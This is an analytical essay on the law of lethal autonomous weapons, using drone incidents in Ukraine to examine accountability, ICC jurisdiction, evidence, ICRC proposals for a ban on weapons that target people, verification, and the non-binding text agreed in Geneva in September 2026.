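| The station was a military objective, but the software often hit the wrong thing | Yes, if the attack was indiscriminate or he neglected precautions | Doubtful at the ICC, more likely in Ukraine |
| Nothing, because nobody had tested the software | Yes, for failing to take precautions | Probably not, though his superiors may face discipline |
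| Thorough tests had found no problem, and the error was unforeseeable | Probably not | No |

The reply fully covers the case in the first row, which Ukrainian officials believe happened in Zaporizhzhia. Local air defence commanders told Kramer that Russia was aiming its test drones at pumps and propane tanks, as well as military recruitment centres. If they are right, people selected a civilian target and the software only handled the details of the attack.

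In the last row, three people are dead and nobody is to blame, which is the case that worried Matthias and Sparrow. Defenders of autonomous weapons answer that war has always produced accidents for which nobody is guilty, such as those caused by a faulty fuse, and that these raise no philosophical difficulty. That answer is fair as long as such errors are rare, but it would be less persuasive if an army sent thousands of drones and described each death as a separate accident.

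But truly unforeseeable errors are probably rarer than the argument assumes. Nobody can predict which picture a recognition program will misread, but anyone who has tested it knows that it will misread some. The larger gap is in the two middle rows, where people could have foreseen the deaths but did not intend them. This gap exists because international criminal law mostly leaves carelessness unpunished, including that of a gunner who fires on the wrong village. Autonomous weapons widen it by dividing the work among people who may each have behaved fairly reasonably. The operator trusts the developer's accuracy figures, the developer assumes that commanders will keep the drone away from civilians, and the commander relies on whoever approved it.

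In *War Torts* (2016), Rebecca Crootof, an American law professor, proposed closing the gap by making states pay for serious harm done by autonomous weapons, without anyone having to prove a crime. This would compensate families in Zaporizhzhia, if Russia ever paid, and give armies a reason to test their software. It would not satisfy those who think a person should answer for a killing. The non-binding text that governments agreed in Geneva in September 2026 also contains wording on accountability.

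### What the International Criminal Court can reach

Ukraine became a member of the ICC on 1 January 2025. The court already had jurisdiction over crimes on Ukrainian territory because Ukraine had accepted it in declarations covering November 2013 onwards. The prosecutor opened an investigation in March 2022. Russia is not a member. It signed the Rome Statute in 2000 but never ratified it, and announced in 2016 that it did not intend to. It rejects the court's authority over its citizens, and opened criminal cases against the prosecutor and several judges after the court issued an arrest warrant for Vladimir Putin in March 2023.

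The court can try anyone for a war crime committed on a member's territory, so the statute does not require Russia's consent. The city of Zaporizhzhia is Ukrainian, although Russia claims to have annexed the region around it. The court could still try a Russian operator who launched the drone from Russian or occupied territory, because the attack took effect in Ukraine.

Three deaths would probably not lead to an ICC case, since the court concentrates on grave crimes and senior suspects, but a campaign of such strikes might. In 2024 its judges issued warrants for four Russian commanders and officials, including the former defence minister Sergei Shoigu and the chief of the general staff, Valery Gerasimov, over missile strikes on Ukraine's electricity network. A prosecutor could build a similar case from attacks on dozens of petrol stations, if the stations were civilian, and include the strike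 in Zaporizhzhia as one incident. Even with warrants, the court could not try suspects who stayed in Russia, because it has no police and cannot hold a trial in the defendant's absence. Ukrainian courts can, but a conviction has limited effect on someone living safely in Russia.

Ukraine has partly protected its soldiers from prosecution by the International Criminal Court (ICC). When it joined, it used Article 124 of the court's statute to declare that for seven years it does not accept the court's jurisdiction over war crimes allegedly committed by its citizens. Article 124 lets a new member exclude war crimes committed "by its nationals or on its territory". Some lawyers doubt that a state can choose only half of the phrase, as Ukraine did, and the court has not ruled on it. If the declaration is valid, the ICC can prosecute a Russian for an autonomous attack in Zaporizhzhia but not a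 Ukrainian for the same conduct until 2032. This could matter because the former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov said that Ukraine is testing drones that select their own targets in Crimea. Meduza reports no known deaths from those tests.

The test near Bakhmut may fall outside this protection because it took place in 2023 or 2024, before the seven years began. The court's jurisdiction then rested on Ukraine's earlier declarations. The prosecutor has said that the investigation covers crimes by any person, although Kyiv worded the second declaration with Russian leaders in mind. If the drones killed a Russian who was surrendering, the court could probably investigate, but a conviction would require proof that somebody in the unit had the necessary intent. Ukraine must prosecute serious violations by its own forces whatever the ICC does.

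### Proving it without video or logs

Video from a piloted drone may survive on the operator's equipment, other people may have seen it, and the enemy may have intercepted the signal. Such a recording can show that a man had his hands up and that the pilot continued the attack. A drone without a link to an operator can only keep a recording on board, where the explosion will usually destroy it.

Missing evidence affects some charges more than others. Prosecutors need little more than the crater, the wreckage and some witnesses to show that Russia attacked a petrol station. But to show what an operator intended, they need the mission instructions, the test results and the messages between the operator, the developer and the commander, nearly all of which are in Russia. Without logs, they may also be unable to say whether the drone failed to detect the wall, lost its position or was steering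 towards something else. A defendant can then blame the software without anyone being able to check the claim.

The recovered modules provide some of the missing evidence of intent. A drone doesn't record what its pilot intended, but a list of objects that the software will attack is rather like a written order. If the list includes propane tanks and nothing military, the Russian ministry's claim that it attacks stations only because the army uses them becomes less convincing. The list cannot show who loaded it or what that person had heard about a particular station.

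A court would want to know who had handled the modules and whether independent experts had read the data. In the published accounts, Ukrainian officials and experts examined the code, while Nvidia only identified its product from photographs. Russia can easily make the next investigation harder by encrypting the modules or programming them to erase themselves.

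## Are the existing rules enough, or is new law needed?

The law of war already restricts attacks like the one near Bakhmut, and courts could punish some of the people responsible for an unlawful one. The United States and Russia think the existing rules are enough. The ICRC and most governments want a treaty that bans some autonomous weapons and limits the rest. Other critics object to machines killing anyone, even lawful targets. Many in the Ukrainian arms industry fear that restraint could lead their country to lose the war.

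### The case for keeping the existing rules

The rules on attacks limit who or what an attacker may hit and how much harm to civilians the attack may cause, whatever technology is used. In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice held that humanitarian law covers all weapons, including future ones. Even the ICRC calls the existing principles "technology neutral". General rules also have the advantage that a manufacturer cannot escape them by arguing that its product falls outside a treaty's definition.

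The American law professor Michael Schmitt made the classic legal argument against banning autonomous weapons in 2013. In his view, a weapon is unlawful in itself only if nobody could use it lawfully in the circumstances it is meant for. Deserts and the open sea contain few civilians, so a general ban would also outlaw attacks that endanger no civilians. He thought the law should judge each attack rather than ban the weapons altogether.

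The United States argues along similar lines in Geneva. *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), by Gerald Mako and Aasim Al-Thani for the Lieber Institute, describes how the US delegation rejected the term "human control" at the expert group's March 2026 session and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. Pentagon Directive 3000.09 requires weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The appropriate level varies, since a system that shoots down incoming drones may have only seconds to react, while a loitering munition over a city usually leaves more time for a person to look. The US delegation argues that a single fixed standard would suit neither case and would hold back law-abiding armies against enemies who ignored it.

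Many delegations considered the American phrase too weak to protect civilians, according to WILPF, the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom. The choice between "good faith" and "control" would matter in a case like the Ukrainian test. The commander of that unit may have planned the attack carefully and in good faith, but he had no control over the drones once they began to search.

Russia also says that people must remain responsible for the use of force, but that each state should decide how they exercise control. *No New Rules Needed* (Mako, Lieber Institute, 2026) lists the methods Russia accepts, which include limits on targets, area and time, realistic testing, operator training, and the ability to intervene or switch the weapon off. The ICRC wants many of the same measures, but disagrees with Russia about whether a state may decide for itself which of them to apply.

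Both governments add that autonomous weapons could spare civilians. In a 2020 statement to the expert group, *Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)*, the United States pointed out that the group's own guiding principles recognise that the technology can help armies comply with the law. Russia says the weapons would be more precise and immune to fatigue and stress. The American roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued that a robot does not need to protect itself, so it can hold its fire until a target is confirmed, whereas a frightened soldier might shoot first.

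This argument is sound for some weapons, but precision only means that a drone hits what it aims at. A precise drone that misidentifies a farmer as a soldier will hit the farmer. Arkin's robot also needs software that can detect when an identification is uncertain, and instructions to hold fire when it is. "Terminator mode" as Kokhanovskyy described it had no such instructions.

Mako answers the Russian claim by pointing to Russia's record. Short-range drones killed 577 civilians and injured 3,288 in Ukraine in 2025, 120% more casualties than the year before. Some Russian pilots deliberately hunted civilians. This record makes Russia an unconvincing advocate of precise weapons, but it is weak evidence about autonomous weapons because people piloted most of those drones. Existing law also already forbids deliberate attacks on civilians, so no new treaty is needed to make them illegal.

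A better objection to relying on existing law is that states can accept the same rules and still disagree about what the rules require. Open questions include whether each strike is a separate attack, whether software may verify a target, and whether operators without video must still try to find out what their drones will hit. Two competent lawyers could agree on every fact of the test near Bakhmut and reach opposite conclusions about whether it was lawful.

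Courts rarely settle such questions because few targeting cases reach them. National weapons reviews do not settle them either, because they are mostly secret and each state applies its own reading of the law. The United States has not joined Additional Protocol I, although it reviews its weapons as a matter of policy. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chairs the expert group, told Reuters that other states want new rules to close gaps in accountability, as ThePrint reported in March 2026.

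A government can also change its own policy far more easily than a treaty. Mako and Al-Thani mention a dispute between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic, which wanted contractual limits on the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon insisted on access for "any lawful use". How much that phrase permits depends on how clear the law is.

### What the Red Cross would add

The ICRC agrees with the United States that existing law applies to autonomous weapons, but argues in a short advocacy paper that this law leaves some questions unanswered. It says the aim is to prevent the worst autonomous weapons, not to ban them all. Clear rules would also help developers, who could avoid paying to redesign weapons that lawyers reject.

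The ICRC proposes banning autonomous weapons that target people and those whose functioning and effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict or explain. For all other autonomous weapons, it proposes limits on their targets and on the area, duration and scale of their use, along with rules on human supervision. In August 2026 it submitted a working paper to the expert group with comments on the chair's draft based on these proposals.

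In the paper, the ICRC asked states to keep two paragraphs on unpredictable weapons that were already in the draft, and did not ask for a new one. One prohibited the use of weapons whose effects in an attack nobody can anticipate and limit as the law requires. The other required the operation of weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. The ICRC thinks these paragraphs mostly spell out the existing ban on indiscriminate weapons. It worries most about software that keeps learning after launch, and about swarms whose members affect one another in unplanned ways.

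The difficulty is deciding how much understanding is enough. Nobody can fully explain why a neural network recognises a truck in one picture and misses it in the next. Requiring a full explanation would therefore ban nearly every weapon that finds its targets by camera, while accepting any measured error rate would add little to existing law. A reasonable standard would require the user to have test results from similar conditions that allow him to judge who is likely to be hit. A recognition program that stays the same during flight could meet this standard. Whether the ten quadcopters met it depends on what the unit had learned about them beforehand.

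The proposed ban on targeting people is much clearer. It would prohibit states from developing or using weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", or weapons whose target profile represents people. The quoted phrase comes almost word for word from the definition of an anti-personnel mine in the 1997 treaty that banned those mines. Besides the danger to wounded and surrendering soldiers, the ICRC fears that police would adopt such weapons, although human rights law allows police to use force only as a last resort. It also expects armed groups and criminals to acquire the weapons.

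Campaigners had argued for this ban years earlier. *Targeting people* (2019), by Article 36, a British group named after the rule on weapons reviews, mentioned concern that algorithmic bias could make software misidentify some groups of people more often than others. In the ICRC's *The machines must not choose who dies* (2026), Eberechukwu Owuamanam warned that automated force would do the most harm to those least able to build such weapons or resist them. *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) reports that Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, also wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people "by design or in practice". That wording would cover a drone that was built to find vehicles but attacks people at the front.

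Finally, the working paper asked states to limit the targets of autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature. Earlier drafts by the chair had contained this limit, but the draft report of July 2026 did not. Without it and the ban on targeting people, the text came close to restating existing law. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) had already complained in January that the draft prohibitions largely restated existing law. The ICRC nevertheless urged states to preserve the draft as a starting point for negotiations. On 3 December, its *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026) still called for a ban on targeting people.

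### How the proposals would apply to the test

The test may have been lawful under existing law if the unit knew the area well, kept the search short and had some way of sparing soldiers who surrendered. Under the ICRC's proposals, its legality would depend mainly on what the software was searching for.

| What triggers the drone | Existing law | The ICRC's proposals |
|---|---|---|
| A soldier on foot | Possibly lawful | Prohibited |
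| A civilian truck that soldiers have borrowed | Possibly lawful | Prohibited, because the truck is not military by nature |
| A purpose-built army truck with soldiers inside | Possibly lawful | Possibly lawful, if the attack respects the other limits |

Kokhanovskyy's phrase "everything it sees will be killed" suggests that the software was looking for people as well as vehicles. If so, the ban would prohibit the drones, because it covers weapons designed to target people. It would apply however carefully the unit chose the area, and even if the drones had hit only the truck. It would also prohibit developing them. Lawyers would no longer need to establish whether a particular soldier had raised his hands in time.

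The last row shows that, oddly, the ban would not protect the soldiers in the truck, even though they could die without anyone having looked at them. The ICRC accepts this because army vehicles are easier to recognise and seldom become civilian within minutes. Its proposal reduces mistakes but still allows machines to kill people.

One argument against the ban is that without these drones, armies would shell the trenches instead and might kill more civilians. That could happen, but the ban would still allow piloted drones and terminal guidance, because a person chooses the target in both. It would prohibit only attacks on people nobody has chosen as targets, where the attacker knows least about the victims.

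The ICRC also argued that a ban would work best if states agreed on it before anyone developed such weapons. The 1995 ban on blinding lasers came this early. If Kokhanovskyy's account is true, it is too late to do the same for autonomous weapons that target people. A later ban is still possible, since states banned anti-personnel mines after decades of use. But armies will be more reluctant to give up a weapon they already rely on.

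### Is it wrong for a machine to kill a lawful target?

If a drone never mistook a civilian for a soldier and always spared the wounded, the ICRC's legal objections would lose most of their force, but Mariarosaria Taddeo's objection about dignity would remain. She argues that killing a person is so serious that somebody should recognise the victim as a human being and judge that his death is justified. An autonomous weapon kills a man if a pattern of pixels matches a target profile. Nobody has considered whether he should die, so in her view the weapon treats him as an object to be sorted.

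UN Secretary-General António Guterres and Mirjana Spoljaric, president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), used similarly moral language in August 2026, calling the autonomous targeting of humans a "moral red line" that the world was dangerously close to crossing (Al-Monitor, 2026). In earlier work on ethics, summarised in L'Osservatorio's *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems*, the ICRC also objected to the loss of human agency and the erosion of moral responsibility.

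The Martens clause connects such arguments to the law. The Russian diplomat Fyodor Martens proposed it at the Hague peace conference of 1899, when governments could not agree on the status of civilians who took up arms against an occupying army. Under the modern version, in Article 1 of Additional Protocol I, civilians and combatants in cases not covered by treaties remain protected by custom, "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience".

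Lawyers read the clause in at least three ways. On the narrowest reading, it is a reminder to states that customary law still applies when a treaty doesn't cover a subject. On a middle reading, it helps interpret unclear rules, so doubts about surrendering to a drone would count in the soldier's favour. On the broadest reading, humanity and public conscience are themselves sources of law, so a weapon that offended them could be illegal without a treaty. No international court has banned a weapon based on the clause alone, and the middle reading is the easiest to defend.

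The dictates of the public conscience are also hard to establish. In Ipsos polls across more than 20 countries, about six in ten people opposed autonomous weapons. But a 2016 study by the political scientist Michael Horowitz found that Americans became more favourable when told that other countries were developing them. Another possible measure is the number of countries that support a binding treaty, which Stop Killer Robots (2026) puts at 130. But a government can want a treaty without believing that the weapons are already illegal.

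The usual objection to the dignity argument is that shells and mines do not recognise dignity either. A shell kills people the gunner has never seen, and a mine kills whoever steps on it. If autonomous drones are wrong for this reason, so were most weapons used in the past century. A soldier might also prefer a quick death from a drone to a slow one from burning fuel thrown by a human enemy.

Defenders of the argument can answer that the gunner has at least decided to fire at these men's trench at this moment, and can ask himself whether he should. That difference is real, but it is small when the gunner has only coordinates. Comparing the drones with mines helps the drones' defenders less, because most states have banned anti-personnel mines, although they did so mainly because of civilian casualties.

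People can also approve strikes with very little thought. Mako and Al-Thani describe Israel's Lavender system, which listed tens of thousands of suspected fighters in Gaza. Officers often spent about twenty seconds on each name before approving a strike, and the reported error rate was 10%. Lavender was not an autonomous weapon, because people approved the strikes, but it is hard to see how a twenty-second review respected the victims' dignity more than a drone would. Anyone who bases a ban on dignity should therefore also require that the person deciding has enough time and information.

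Dignity is too disputed to show that a careful autonomous attack is illegal today, but it can still be a good reason for a new rule. States already forbid using poison or lasers designed to blind, even against soldiers an enemy may lawfully shoot. Those bans exist mainly to prevent unnecessary suffering, and states could decide that soldiers should not have to face being chosen as targets by a machine either.

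### Jamming, Russia and Ukraine's policy

The Ukrainian argument from necessity begins with jamming. Terminal guidance lets a drone complete its attack despite jamming, but only if the pilot has already found a target. If the pilot loses the video feed before then, the drone can attack a moving or newly arrived target only if it can find the target itself. Russia has the same problem, and the drones recovered in Zaporizhzhia indicate that it is working on the same solution. Perrin de Brichambaut (2025), writing for Finabel, a Brussels organisation of European armies, argued that Ukraine must match Russia's investment in drones and AI to remain competitive.

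Andrew Hoskins, who studies AI and war at the University of Edinburgh, made the argument more generally in UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* (August 2026). He said that "when facing an existential threat, you will use whatever means possible," and that international law will always clash with that to some extent.

This may be right as a prediction, but it fails as a legal defence, because the rules on attacks already take military needs into account and contain no further exception for a country that is losing. The American judges who tried the German generals after the Second World War and established the Rendulic rule held that armies must follow the law even if they lose the war as a result. Ukraine's right to defend itself does not change the rules on how it may fight.

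Fibre-optic cable offers another way round jamming. Mako points out that drones guided through a cable keep their link under heavy electronic attack, so the pilot can still see the target and call off the strike. But the cable adds weight, can snag on trees or break, and limits how far the drone can fly. Fibre therefore removes part of the need for autonomy, mostly at shorter ranges.

Necessity is a stronger argument against accepting new limits than against obeying existing ones. A country under invasion can reasonably refuse to give up a weapon that its enemy will keep. Several governments have applied this reasoning to landmines. Ukraine announced in July 2025 that it was suspending its obligations under the treaty banning anti-personnel mines, and Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have since left it because of the threat from Russia, which never joined.

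Ukraine's official position on autonomous weapons is more cautious than its arms makers' position. UNITED24 Media cites the defence ministry's rule that a person must verify the target in the final stage, but also says that Ukraine has no official policy or framework on deploying autonomous weapons. Both can be true if the rule is only an internal instruction. Former minister Mykhailo Fedorov said Ukraine was testing drones that select their own targets in Crimea, which suggests that the rule has exceptions or that the ministry does not apply it to tests.

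Ukrainian developers also emphasise that people make the decision to kill, according to The Cairo Review's *Governing AI Under Fire in Ukraine*, which attributes this to military pragmatism and ethical caution. One practical reason is that a drone attacking every soldier it finds may attack Ukrainian soldiers, whose positions can be a few hundred metres from the Russian ones and change overnight. The Cairo Review adds that battlefield pressures are pushing the limits of this approach.

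Hoskins called the idea of keeping a human in the loop "a nonsensical argument", because operators are under constant pressure to defer to the machine's speed and authority. That pressure depends on the task. An officer with hundreds of names to approve will probably trust the list, while a drone pilot looking at one truck on a screen has a better chance of noticing a red cross. The ministry's rule is useful as long as units give the pilot time to look.

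Ukraine was reportedly willing to accept a new protocol on autonomous weapons, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that it cannot risk restraint. But accepting one may be less of a sacrifice than it seems. Under Article 7 of the CCW, a state that has accepted a protocol is bound by it in relation to other states that have also accepted it. If Russia stayed out, the protocol would not normally bind Ukraine in this war. The mine ban, by contrast, applies whatever the enemy does. A protocol that Russia rejected would therefore put few limits on Ukraine at the front and give people there little protection.

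### Could anyone check that states comply?

Even if Russia and Ukraine both accepted a ban, each would want to know whether the other was obeying it. An inspector can measure a missile or take a sample from a chemical plant, but on a quadcopter he would find a camera and a small computer, which terminal guidance also needs. The forbidden part would be a few files, which a soldier could remove before the inspection and reload afterwards.

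The chair's drafts offered little help. In December 2025, the CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025) encouraged states to exchange information about their weapons reviews voluntarily, subject to national security and commercial secrecy, so a state with something to hide could say nothing. Even inspectors with access to the software might be unsure how a drone would behave at the front because, as Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) points out, AI systems are hard to test by traditional methods.

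Opponents of a treaty can argue that a ban nobody can verify would restrain only honest states. But the same is true of the existing rule of distinction, which has no inspectors. The protocol on blinding lasers also has no inspectors, yet no army is known to have used such weapons widely. Blinding lasers were never as useful to armies as drones that can fly through jamming, however, so the comparison is only partly reassuring.

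A ban on weapons that target people would also change what investigators need to prove. At present, a list of target types on a recovered drone is only one piece of evidence about whether a particular attack was unlawful. Under a ban, a drone with "person" on its list would itself be evidence of a violation, whoever it had hit. Investigators in Zaporizhzhia found a list of target objects because it was unencrypted, but an army that wanted to break the ban would presumably encrypt its lists.

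The physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed a different check in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013). For every attack, the army would keep a sealed record of what the operator saw and ordered. It would also give an international body the record's hash, a short code calculated from the file that changes if anyone alters the file. The hash reveals nothing about the operation. If somebody later questioned the attack, the state would hand over the record, and inspectors would recalculate the hash to check whether anyone had altered the record.

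This could work for terminal guidance, because the record would show a person choosing the target before the link failed. The unit that sent the ten quadcopters could have recorded only their launch. A record without a person's choice of target would suggest that the drones had picked their own, but inspectors would first have to learn of the attack and ask for the record. An army could also fake a record, or deposit none and hope that nobody noticed one attack among the thousands of drone flights on the front each day.

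## What did governments agree on in September 2026?

On the night of 4 September 2026, the expert group in Geneva adopted by consensus a non-binding set of elements for a possible instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. The text describes these weapons, prohibits uses that are mostly illegal already, and lists measures meant to keep people in control of other uses. The ten quadcopters Kokhanovskyy described fit the text's description of an autonomous weapon, but whether the unit's use of them conflicts with the text depends mostly on unpublished facts.

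### How the text came about

The parties to the CCW first discussed autonomous weapons at an informal meeting in 2014. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, they decided to set up the expert group at a review conference in 2016. The group started work the next year, and in 2019 it agreed on eleven guiding principles, including that humans must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons. But the states still had no agreed definition of the weapons they were discussing, and *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (Work, 2021) noted that this hampered the talks.

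Many governments hoped the next review conference, in December 2021, would open negotiations on a treaty. The United States and Russia were among those opposed, and because the convention works by consensus, the conference could only extend the discussions. The group met for ten days in 2022 (United Nations, *Report of the 2022 session of the Group of Governmental Experts*, 2022).

In November 2023 the parties gave the group the more specific task of formulating "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The last phrase made the mandate acceptable to both camps because it allowed the instrument to be either a treaty or a political declaration.

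Robert in den Bosch, who chaired the group from 2024, revised a draft of the whole set, called the rolling text, after each round of talks. A few days after the adoption, he told delegates that the group had spent 30 days on it in formal meetings over three years (the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*). In September 2025 Brazil said on behalf of 42 states that the draft was already good enough to start negotiations. More than 70 states held that view a year later, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

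The last session began on 31 August 2026. The chair had already issued a new rolling text in June, a draft report in July and further suggestions in August, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a set of unofficial automatic transcripts. He circulated another revision on the Thursday morning, with a day and a half left. On Friday evening he proposed to "stop the clock", the diplomatic custom of continuing a meeting past its deadline as if the date had not changed. This is probably why AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) dated the agreement to Saturday.

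AFP and the Italian Foreign Ministry (2026) both reported that 128 states, the number of parties to the convention, had agreed. Consensus means that no state present objected, so it is weaker evidence of support than 128 votes in favour.

### Which weapons does it cover?

Paragraph 25 of the adopted report, which Aurel Sari quotes in EJIL: Talk!, describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technological components. The table compares the paragraph's key phrases with the December 2025 draft from the CCW GGE on LAWS and with the chair's later wording. Sari (2026) quotes that later wording in a working paper, and it matches the June draft.

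| | December 2025 | June 2026 | Adopted text |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the parts belong together | "functionally integrated combination" | "functionally integrated technological components" | "operating together" |
| What the system does | "can identify, select, and engage a target" | "can identify, select, and engage a target" | "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" |
| Effect on the target | No condition | No condition | "in a way that results in loss of life" |
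| Who does not intervene | "a human operator in the execution of these tasks" | "a human operating the system" | "a human being operating the system" |

An earlier version of the description was broader in one respect. In November 2024 the group provisionally agreed to cover systems that identify "and/or" select a target before engaging it (Congressional Research Service, 2025). Since December 2025 the description has covered only systems that do both, which excludes a drone that finds possible targets but leaves the choice to its pilot.

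The condition about loss of life was a late compromise. On 1 September, Greece and Israel supported adding the words "with lethal force" (United Nations transcript, 1 September). Belgium feared that these words would exclude cyber weapons and weapons designed not to kill, and Canada preferred plain "force". The adopted phrase mentions death, but under subparagraph (b) a weapon still counts if someone can also use it without killing. Shortly before the adoption, the chair stated for the record that "is capable of" applies to the whole description, including how the system engages a target (United Nations transcript, 4 September). On his reading, the text covers a drone that can kill people even when its operators use it only to destroy empty vehicles. He added that the group had considered but not adopted proposals based on a system's design purpose or primary function. A manufacturer therefore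 could not exclude a drone by advertising it as an anti-tank weapon.

Under subparagraph (a), a weapon is still autonomous if people only set the characteristics of possible targets, but not if the people planning or carrying out the attack have determined the specific target or a "specific group of targets". Norway's delegate said this exception would cover, for example, one enemy vehicle with a known licence plate or "that convoy of enemy tanks moving down that road". The chair's example was a particular formation that the personnel had identified. The exception does not cover a category such as "enemy vehicles" from which the software selects targets itself.

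Terminal guidance normally falls under the exception, since a pilot has chosen the target before the software takes over. Some delegations thought the exception was too broad. Brazil wanted it to apply only if people had also considered the circumstances of the engagement, and Norway agreed. Israel replied that a human has already made the critical judgement by choosing the target. China objected that armies have had weapons that activate passively since the First World War, and that their operators can never know exactly when they will activate. It argued that a requirement to determine that moment would cause many non-autonomous weapons to be classed as autonomous. Singapore said that people can only anticipate the circumstances of an attack, not determine them.

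Under the exception, a quadcopter that can work in both ways could be an autonomous weapon on a flight to search a trench and fall outside the text on the next, when its pilot locks it on to a truck. This is because the exception depends on what the personnel do in a particular attack, even though the chair's explanation makes the weapon's capability decisive. Classifying the drone by its use in each attack is sensible for rules about attacks but awkward for a weapons review, which examines the drone before anyone has planned a flight.

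### Sari's criticism of "operating together"

Sari called the report a significant diplomatic breakthrough, but he thinks paragraph 25 leaves it unclear what counts as part of an autonomous weapon system. He gives the example of a military weather station that sends data to a missile battery. The battery can fire without the data, so under the older wording the station was not functionally integrated and was not part of the weapon. Under the new wording, the station might well be "operating together" with the battery.

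The problem is worse in a network. One sensor may spot a vehicle, a computer elsewhere may classify it, and whichever drone is nearest may attack it. The next attack may involve a different sensor and drone. Sari concludes that the parts of the weapon system then vary with the circumstances, and that a state may be unable to identify them in advance. The words "capable of" widen the scope further, so he worries that states might have to review sensors and computers that are not weapons.

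The chair had already answered the first point when he proposed the new wording on 31 August. He said it "ultimately conveys the same meaning" and avoids terms that delegations might understand differently. Sari questions whether the meaning is the same, because engineers integrate a launcher with its missile deliberately, while things can operate together without anyone designing them to.

Delegates' statements the next day support Sari. Israel welcomed the change because it dealt with the "potentially broad scope" of the old wording, so it expected the new phrase to narrow the description. South Africa liked the phrase's breadth, saying it would reflect functions carried out as part of a broader set of systems. The chair may be right that he intended no change, but the two governments still read the phrase differently. Sari's point about "capable of" is weaker as a criticism of the final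 wording, since the earlier drafts had "can", which also refers to capability.

### The prohibitions

The December draft contained three prohibitions on the use of autonomous weapons. The first covered weapons that cause unnecessary suffering, are inherently indiscriminate or cannot be used lawfully for some other reason. The second covered weapons whose effects in an attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law requires in the circumstances. The third prohibited directing autonomous weapons at civilians or civilian objects. The first two were still in the text on the final evening, when Turkey's delegate referred to them by paragraph number.

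All three follow from rules that already bind every army. The second is still useful because it makes the general ban on indiscriminate attacks more specific, requiring a commander to know before launch whom the weapon is likely to hit and how he will limit the harm. The text has the outline of the two-tier approach, which prohibits some autonomous weapons and restricts the rest, but its first tier prohibits only weapons and attacks that were already illegal. The ICRC's proposed ban on weapons that target people was not in the July draft, and the chair did not mention it among his later changes.

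On 3 September the chair deleted a fourth paragraph that would have gone further. Under it, states were not to manufacture, acquire, stockpile or transfer autonomous weapons that nobody can use lawfully, with exceptions for training and countermeasures. According to the United Nations transcript for that day, he said that some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language and that "should" risked weakening existing obligations. Austria, Brazil and Belgium regretted the deletion.

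Ukraine had doubts about that paragraph too. Its delegate asked whether it was meant to match the "never under any circumstances" clauses in treaties on weapons of mass destruction (United Nations transcript). If so, the delegate said, it should use the same words, and if not, the group was creating a new standard whose limits needed more thought. The question was fair, but the deletion matters in practice because a ban on use applies when somebody launches the weapon, and a factory may have made thousands by then.

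### Human judgement and control

In the December draft, "context-appropriate human judgement and control" was needed to keep the use and effects of the weapons lawful. States should ensure it through measures that included the following:

- Operate the weapons under a responsible chain of command, with a human assessing the legal obligations.
- Make sure that those responsible can anticipate and control the effects, for example by limiting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements.
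- Prevent the system from significantly changing its own mission parameters without human intervention, including by learning in real time.
- Make sure that somebody can deactivate the weapon in time, or that it can destroy or neutralise itself.
- Confine the weapon to a defined perimeter and "restrict their use to military objects".

The adopted report kept the word "control", although the US delegation had rejected "human control" in March. Presenting the report, the chair described a requirement of control and human judgement and said that the text specifies how people exercise it. Turkey commented on the rule on mission parameters hours before the adoption, so some form of that rule also remained. The limits on targets, area and duration probably remained too. On 3 September the chair said that one of the measures essentially followed the group's 2023 report, which had asked states to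 set such limits when necessary.

Before July, the chair dropped the restriction to military objects, a change the ICRC complained about. Its December wording was looser than the ICRC's proposed limit to objects that are military by nature, since it arguably allowed attacks on civilian trucks borrowed by armed forces, but no other measure in the draft would have limited the choice of targets as much. Without it, the text still says states should restrict the types of target, but each state may decide which types to allow.

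Delegations disagreed about how much control the remaining words require. Ukraine's delegate said that human judgement and control can vary with the circumstances. Turkey stated for the record that the text does not require constant direct control in every phase of a weapon's use. A commander who sets limits, launches a drone and then loses contact with it could therefore argue that he exercised control in advance. Whether control in advance is enough was one of the main disagreements when the talks began, and the text does not resolve it.

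### Reviews, testing and accountability

The wording of the duty to review new weapons became firmer. The December text said states "should" review them, though it also referred to states' existing legal obligations. By the last evening, Turkey listed the paragraph among those containing "must". States outside Additional Protocol I had worried that it would impose Article 36 on them, so the chair amended it to allow for different national obligations. Ukraine's delegate thought the worry was misplaced, because some states outside the Protocol review their weapons well while some parties to it have no review procedure.

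A second rule covers modifications. The December draft called for another review if a change had a "significant impact" on how the weapon identifies, selects and engages targets, or on its expected effects. Britain proposed "material" instead because weapons reviewers know that standard better, and the chair said on 3 September that he now used it throughout. Software that lets a drone choose its own targets would clearly be a material change, though a new camera mount presumably would not.

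The July draft required the weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable, four words that had not appeared in the December text. Britain objected that the terms have no distinct legal meaning. It said traceability usually means reconstructing the data and logic behind a system's output, not tracing a weapon back to the person responsible. The chair kept the paragraph and added an explanation of what the terms require.

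The December draft also called for "realistic simulations" of how the weapons would be used. Britain wanted simulations only when necessary. Ukraine wanted them to reproduce the actual circumstances of use, and called such evaluation pivotal for reviewing any military AI. Other measures covered training for commanders and operators, understandable controls, and bias, both in the data and in people who trust a machine too readily.

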